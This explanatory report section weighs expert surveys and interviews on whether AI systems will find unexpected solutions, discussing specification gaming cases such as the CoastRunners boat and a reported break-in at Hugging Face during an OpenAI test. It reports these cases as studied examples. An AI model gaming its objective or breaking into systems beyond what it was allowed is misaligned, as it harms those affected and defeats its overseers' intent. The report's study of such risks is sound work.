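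Unreliable checks cause a different problem. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposals, 10 are good, and reviewers approve all 10 but also 5% of the rest. They approve about 60 proposals in total, and only about one in six of those is good. The result will be worse if the system has learned to produce whatever the reviewers tend to approve.

Medicine has had this problem without AI. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives. A large trial then found that patients who took either of two such drugs died more often than those who took a placebo. An AI that searched for treatments using a quick measure, such as heart rhythm, could find many surprising drugs that improve that measure but increase deaths.

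Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that better mathematical ability could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. This is plausible for the mathematical parts of those fields, such as finding a faster algorithm for analysing scans. Better mathematics would not shorten a five-year trial of whether patients live longer. The effect on engineering would vary more, because simulators are accurate enough for antennas and for the optics experiments that Krenn's program designed, but less reliable for a new material that has to last 50 years in seawater.

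Policy ideas are harder still to test, because a government can't run the same country with and without a reform, and people disagree about what would count as success. If a model proposed an unusual tax reform that would work, economists would have little to judge it by except the model's arguments, and a persuasive argument need not be accurate, as the persuasion experiments suggested. Cautious officials will therefore reject some good ideas along with the bad ones, so valid surprises will probably appear more slowly in policy even if models are equally inventive there.

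More things can become easy to check, though. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a group of agents had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November it said the same job took 30 hours. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom Math, a start-up, formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that fills tens of thousands of pages. The company says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. Mathematicians can now check some arguments that were too long for any one person to verify. Medicine and policy have no equivalent, because their answers depend on what happens to people, which a computer cannot work out from axioms.

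## What AI researchers expect

AI researchers have seen many surprises that nobody wrote up, so their expectations add some information to the published cases. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, asked several hundred of them a close version of this report's question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The full survey had 2,778 respondents, 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted. All the respondents had recently published at one of six leading venues for AI research.

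A random subset of the survey's respondents, between 649 and 667 people, judged how likely it was that at least some state-of-the-art AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. The share who answered likely or very likely was 82.3% for "find unexpected ways to achieve goals" and 69.1% for "frequently behave in ways that are surprising to humans".

### What the answers commit people to

Read literally, the first item would be true if even a single system found unexpected ways to achieve goals, and AlphaGo and the CoastRunners boat had already done so seven years before the survey. A respondent could have answered "very likely" based on those cases alone, without any view about general systems or the real world. It is more surprising that nearly 18% of respondents did not think it likely. They may have taken the question to be about regular behaviour, or expected developers to have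 solved the problem by 2043.

The second item is a stronger claim because it includes the word "frequently". If the same people answered both, at least 13% thought it likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to reach goals but did not think it likely that any would surprise people often. Neither item distinguishes valid novel solutions from specification gaming, so someone thinking of Move 37 would have given the same answer as someone thinking of the boat.

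The respondents were also less certain than the percentages suggest. In the survey, an "even chance" meant 40% to 60%, so "likely" starts at about 60%. No more than 55% of respondents chose "very likely" for any trait, which means at least 27% thought unexpected solutions were likely but not very likely.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, of which they analysed 1,580. Neither this article nor AI Impacts' announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, mentions the questions about 2043. They therefore don't show whether researchers' views on unexpected solutions have changed since 2023, when language-model agents could do much less.

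In 2023, the combined forecast on a related question gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In the new survey, that date was 2042. Researchers who expect more capable systems by 2043 would presumably also expect more surprises from them, unless they think better systems will be easier to predict.

### Whether researchers accept the argument

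The 2023 survey asked separately about the general argument that designers leave things out of an objective and a capable system exploits the gap. A person can expect surprises because of a few famous cases without accepting that argument. The survey summarised Stuart Russell's version, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and asked whether it pointed to an important problem. Grace and colleagues report that 41% of respondents called it a very important problem and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other things.

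Interviews give a better idea of researchers' reasons. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences, and the other five were recommendations. According to *Predicting Research Interest in AI Alignment*, Gates described the alignment problem to each researcher, arguing roughly that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates then asked whether the argument seemed valid.

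The researchers were split. Those who disagreed gave several kinds of reason:

- Developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work.
- Testing would catch failures before anyone used the system in the real world.
- Designers would not choose an objective that led to dangerous behaviour.
- People are imperfectly aligned with one another too, and society copes.
- A system doesn't have to be perfectly aligned to be safe enough.

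Only the third comes close to denying that systems will do unexpected things. Testing is useful because designers can't foresee everything, and a researcher who says that alignment needn't be perfect accepts some misalignment. The disagreement was therefore mostly about the danger. That may explain why a claim about surprises alone got over 80% support in the survey, while Gates's version, which combined surprise with danger, divided people.

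Some of these reasons are now easier to check. Tests gave OpenAI warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the break-in happened during a test, so testing is not always safe. The reply that developers fix problems as they go has more support, since developers fixed the problem in most of the game and simulator cases.

Many of the researchers had apparently not settled their views. According to *Quantitative Analysis of Interviews with 97 AI Researchers*, 51% said five to six months after the interview that it had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The figure is self-reported, and some may have wanted to please a friendly interviewer. Still, if one conversation can change a specialist's view of the argument, their first answer probably did not rest on long study of it.

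### Expecting a surprise and expecting harm

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of respondents thought good long-run outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones. Of the subset shown the list of traits, 82.3% expected AI to find unexpected solutions. If that subset was typical, at least half of all respondents held both views. More than half of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

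Still, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Only 20% thought it more likely than not that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices. A person who can't find out why a system chose an unexpected plan has to judge the plan by its results alone, which makes it harder to tell good surprises from bad ones.

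Respondents to the 2024 survey rated a concern closer to specification gaming. Portfolio reports that 46% thought a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 83% said the same about AI making false information easier to spread. A scenario can deserve concern because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and the answers don't show which reason respondents had in mind. But fewer researchers seem to worry about badly set goals than expect systems to reach goals in unexpected ways.

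Hadshar (2023) drew the same distinction from published evidence in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*. Hadshar calls the evidence for specification gaming strong, citing theoretical results, a list of over 70 cases in AI, and many parallels in economics, education and healthcare, but considers its severity unclear. To cause large-scale harm, specification gaming would need a flaw subtle enough that people still used the system somewhere important, but serious enough to produce results very far from what they wanted. No case known at the time had been catastrophic. The break-in at Hugging Face is more serious than any case Hadshar could cite, but it wasn't catastrophic either.

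Most of the clear cases came from toy environments. One exception was a healthcare screening system in use in 2019, which predicted the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients because they have unequal access to care, so the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. The harm was real, but it came from the designers' choice of proxy rather than from an ingenious solution by the system, which predicted costs as it was trained to do.

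Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, and none who were sceptical of it. Several said that examples were only a small part of their reasons for concern about AI systems that seek power. Krakovna, one of the six, keeps the public list of examples. She guessed that she put 60% of the weight on conceptual arguments and 40% on examples.

The review draws heavily on Krakovna's list, and its author worked at AI Impacts, which ran the surveys, so it is not independent of the other evidence. Its conclusion that specification gaming is well established is still easy to accept, because anyone can look up the cases.

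### Newer panels on neighbouring questions

Nobody seems to have put the 2023 items to a large panel since, but three newer studies asked related questions.

The largest was a Delphi study, in which experts rate something anonymously, read one another's reasons, and revise their ratings. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 types of risk over three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, defined as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Because this definition includes financial losses, a catastrophe could be much less severe than the outcomes in the AI Impacts surveys.

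In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 26.8% of the experts named weapons and cyberattacks among their three main concerns, 23.5% named the centralisation of power and 22.1% named disinformation. These are mostly things people might do with AI. The panel also consisted of people who had chosen to work on the subject. Of the 272 experts, 269 had at least two years' experience working on AI risk, and only nine worked for a frontier AI company.

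The shortage of people from these companies may matter, because they have seen the most of what current agents do. Portfolio notes that they are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts surveys too, because their employers publish less at the conferences the surveys draw on. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than the company researchers were. If the two groups also differ about unexpected solutions, the average from a mostly academic sample would be misleading. It is hard to say which group would be nearer the truth, because company researchers know more about the newest systems but also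 have more reason to believe in their power.

All of these answers came before the incidents of summer 2026, and the only poll since then is small. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran between 1 and 9 October. In that survey, 30.4% thought it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would become a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. Still, 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run. The margin of error on each figure is about nine or ten percentage points, even if the sample was random. The questions also differ from those of AI Impacts, so the poll can't show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind.

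In the same poll, 22.3% said that artificial general intelligence already exists, defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. For these researchers, whether a general AI would find unexpected solutions in the real world is already a question about current systems.

### How much weight the opinions can bear

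Surveys like these can show which arguments specialists find persuasive, but not whether the specialists are right, and their record as forecasters is mixed at best. In 2023, their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years, and a 50% chance of solving long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, within 27 years. That left some room for earlier success, but less than three years later GPT-6 Astra solved conjectures that had been open for more than 60 years. This suggests that the respondents underestimated how quickly AI would find unexpected solutions that people wanted, at least in mathematics.

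Wording also has a large effect on survey answers. Some respondents estimated the year by which human-level AI would reach a given probability, and others estimated its probability by a given year. Grace and colleagues report that the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. An item about systems that "achieve goals in ways their designers would object to" might have got far less agreement than the one about "unexpected ways".

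The low response rate is a further problem, though perhaps a smaller one. If 15% of those contacted took part and 82.3% of participants agreed, the true share among everyone contacted could in principle be anywhere from 12% to 97%, though such extremes are unlikely. The organisers found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but they couldn't check whether response rates varied with opinions about surprises.

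Averaging many rough guesses can give a good estimate, but only if people make different mistakes. Suppose n people each make an error of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of the 650 respondents had a correlation of just 0.1, their answers would carry about as much information as those of ten independent people. The 0.1 is a made-up value, but the true correlation is probably not close to zero, because AI researchers read the same papers and know the same examples of agents finding unexpected solutions, such as those involving boats and Lego blocks. The usual margin of error for the 82.3% figure, about three points, doesn't account for the chance that the researchers are wrong.

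Researchers could probably provide better evidence by reporting what they have seen. AI Impacts or a similar group could ask a random sample of them how many systems they trained in the past year, how many reached a goal in a way they hadn't expected, and how many of those solutions they kept. The answers would be imprecise because they would rely on memory, and company staff might not be free to reply. But even rough answers would supply the totals that collections of case reports lack.
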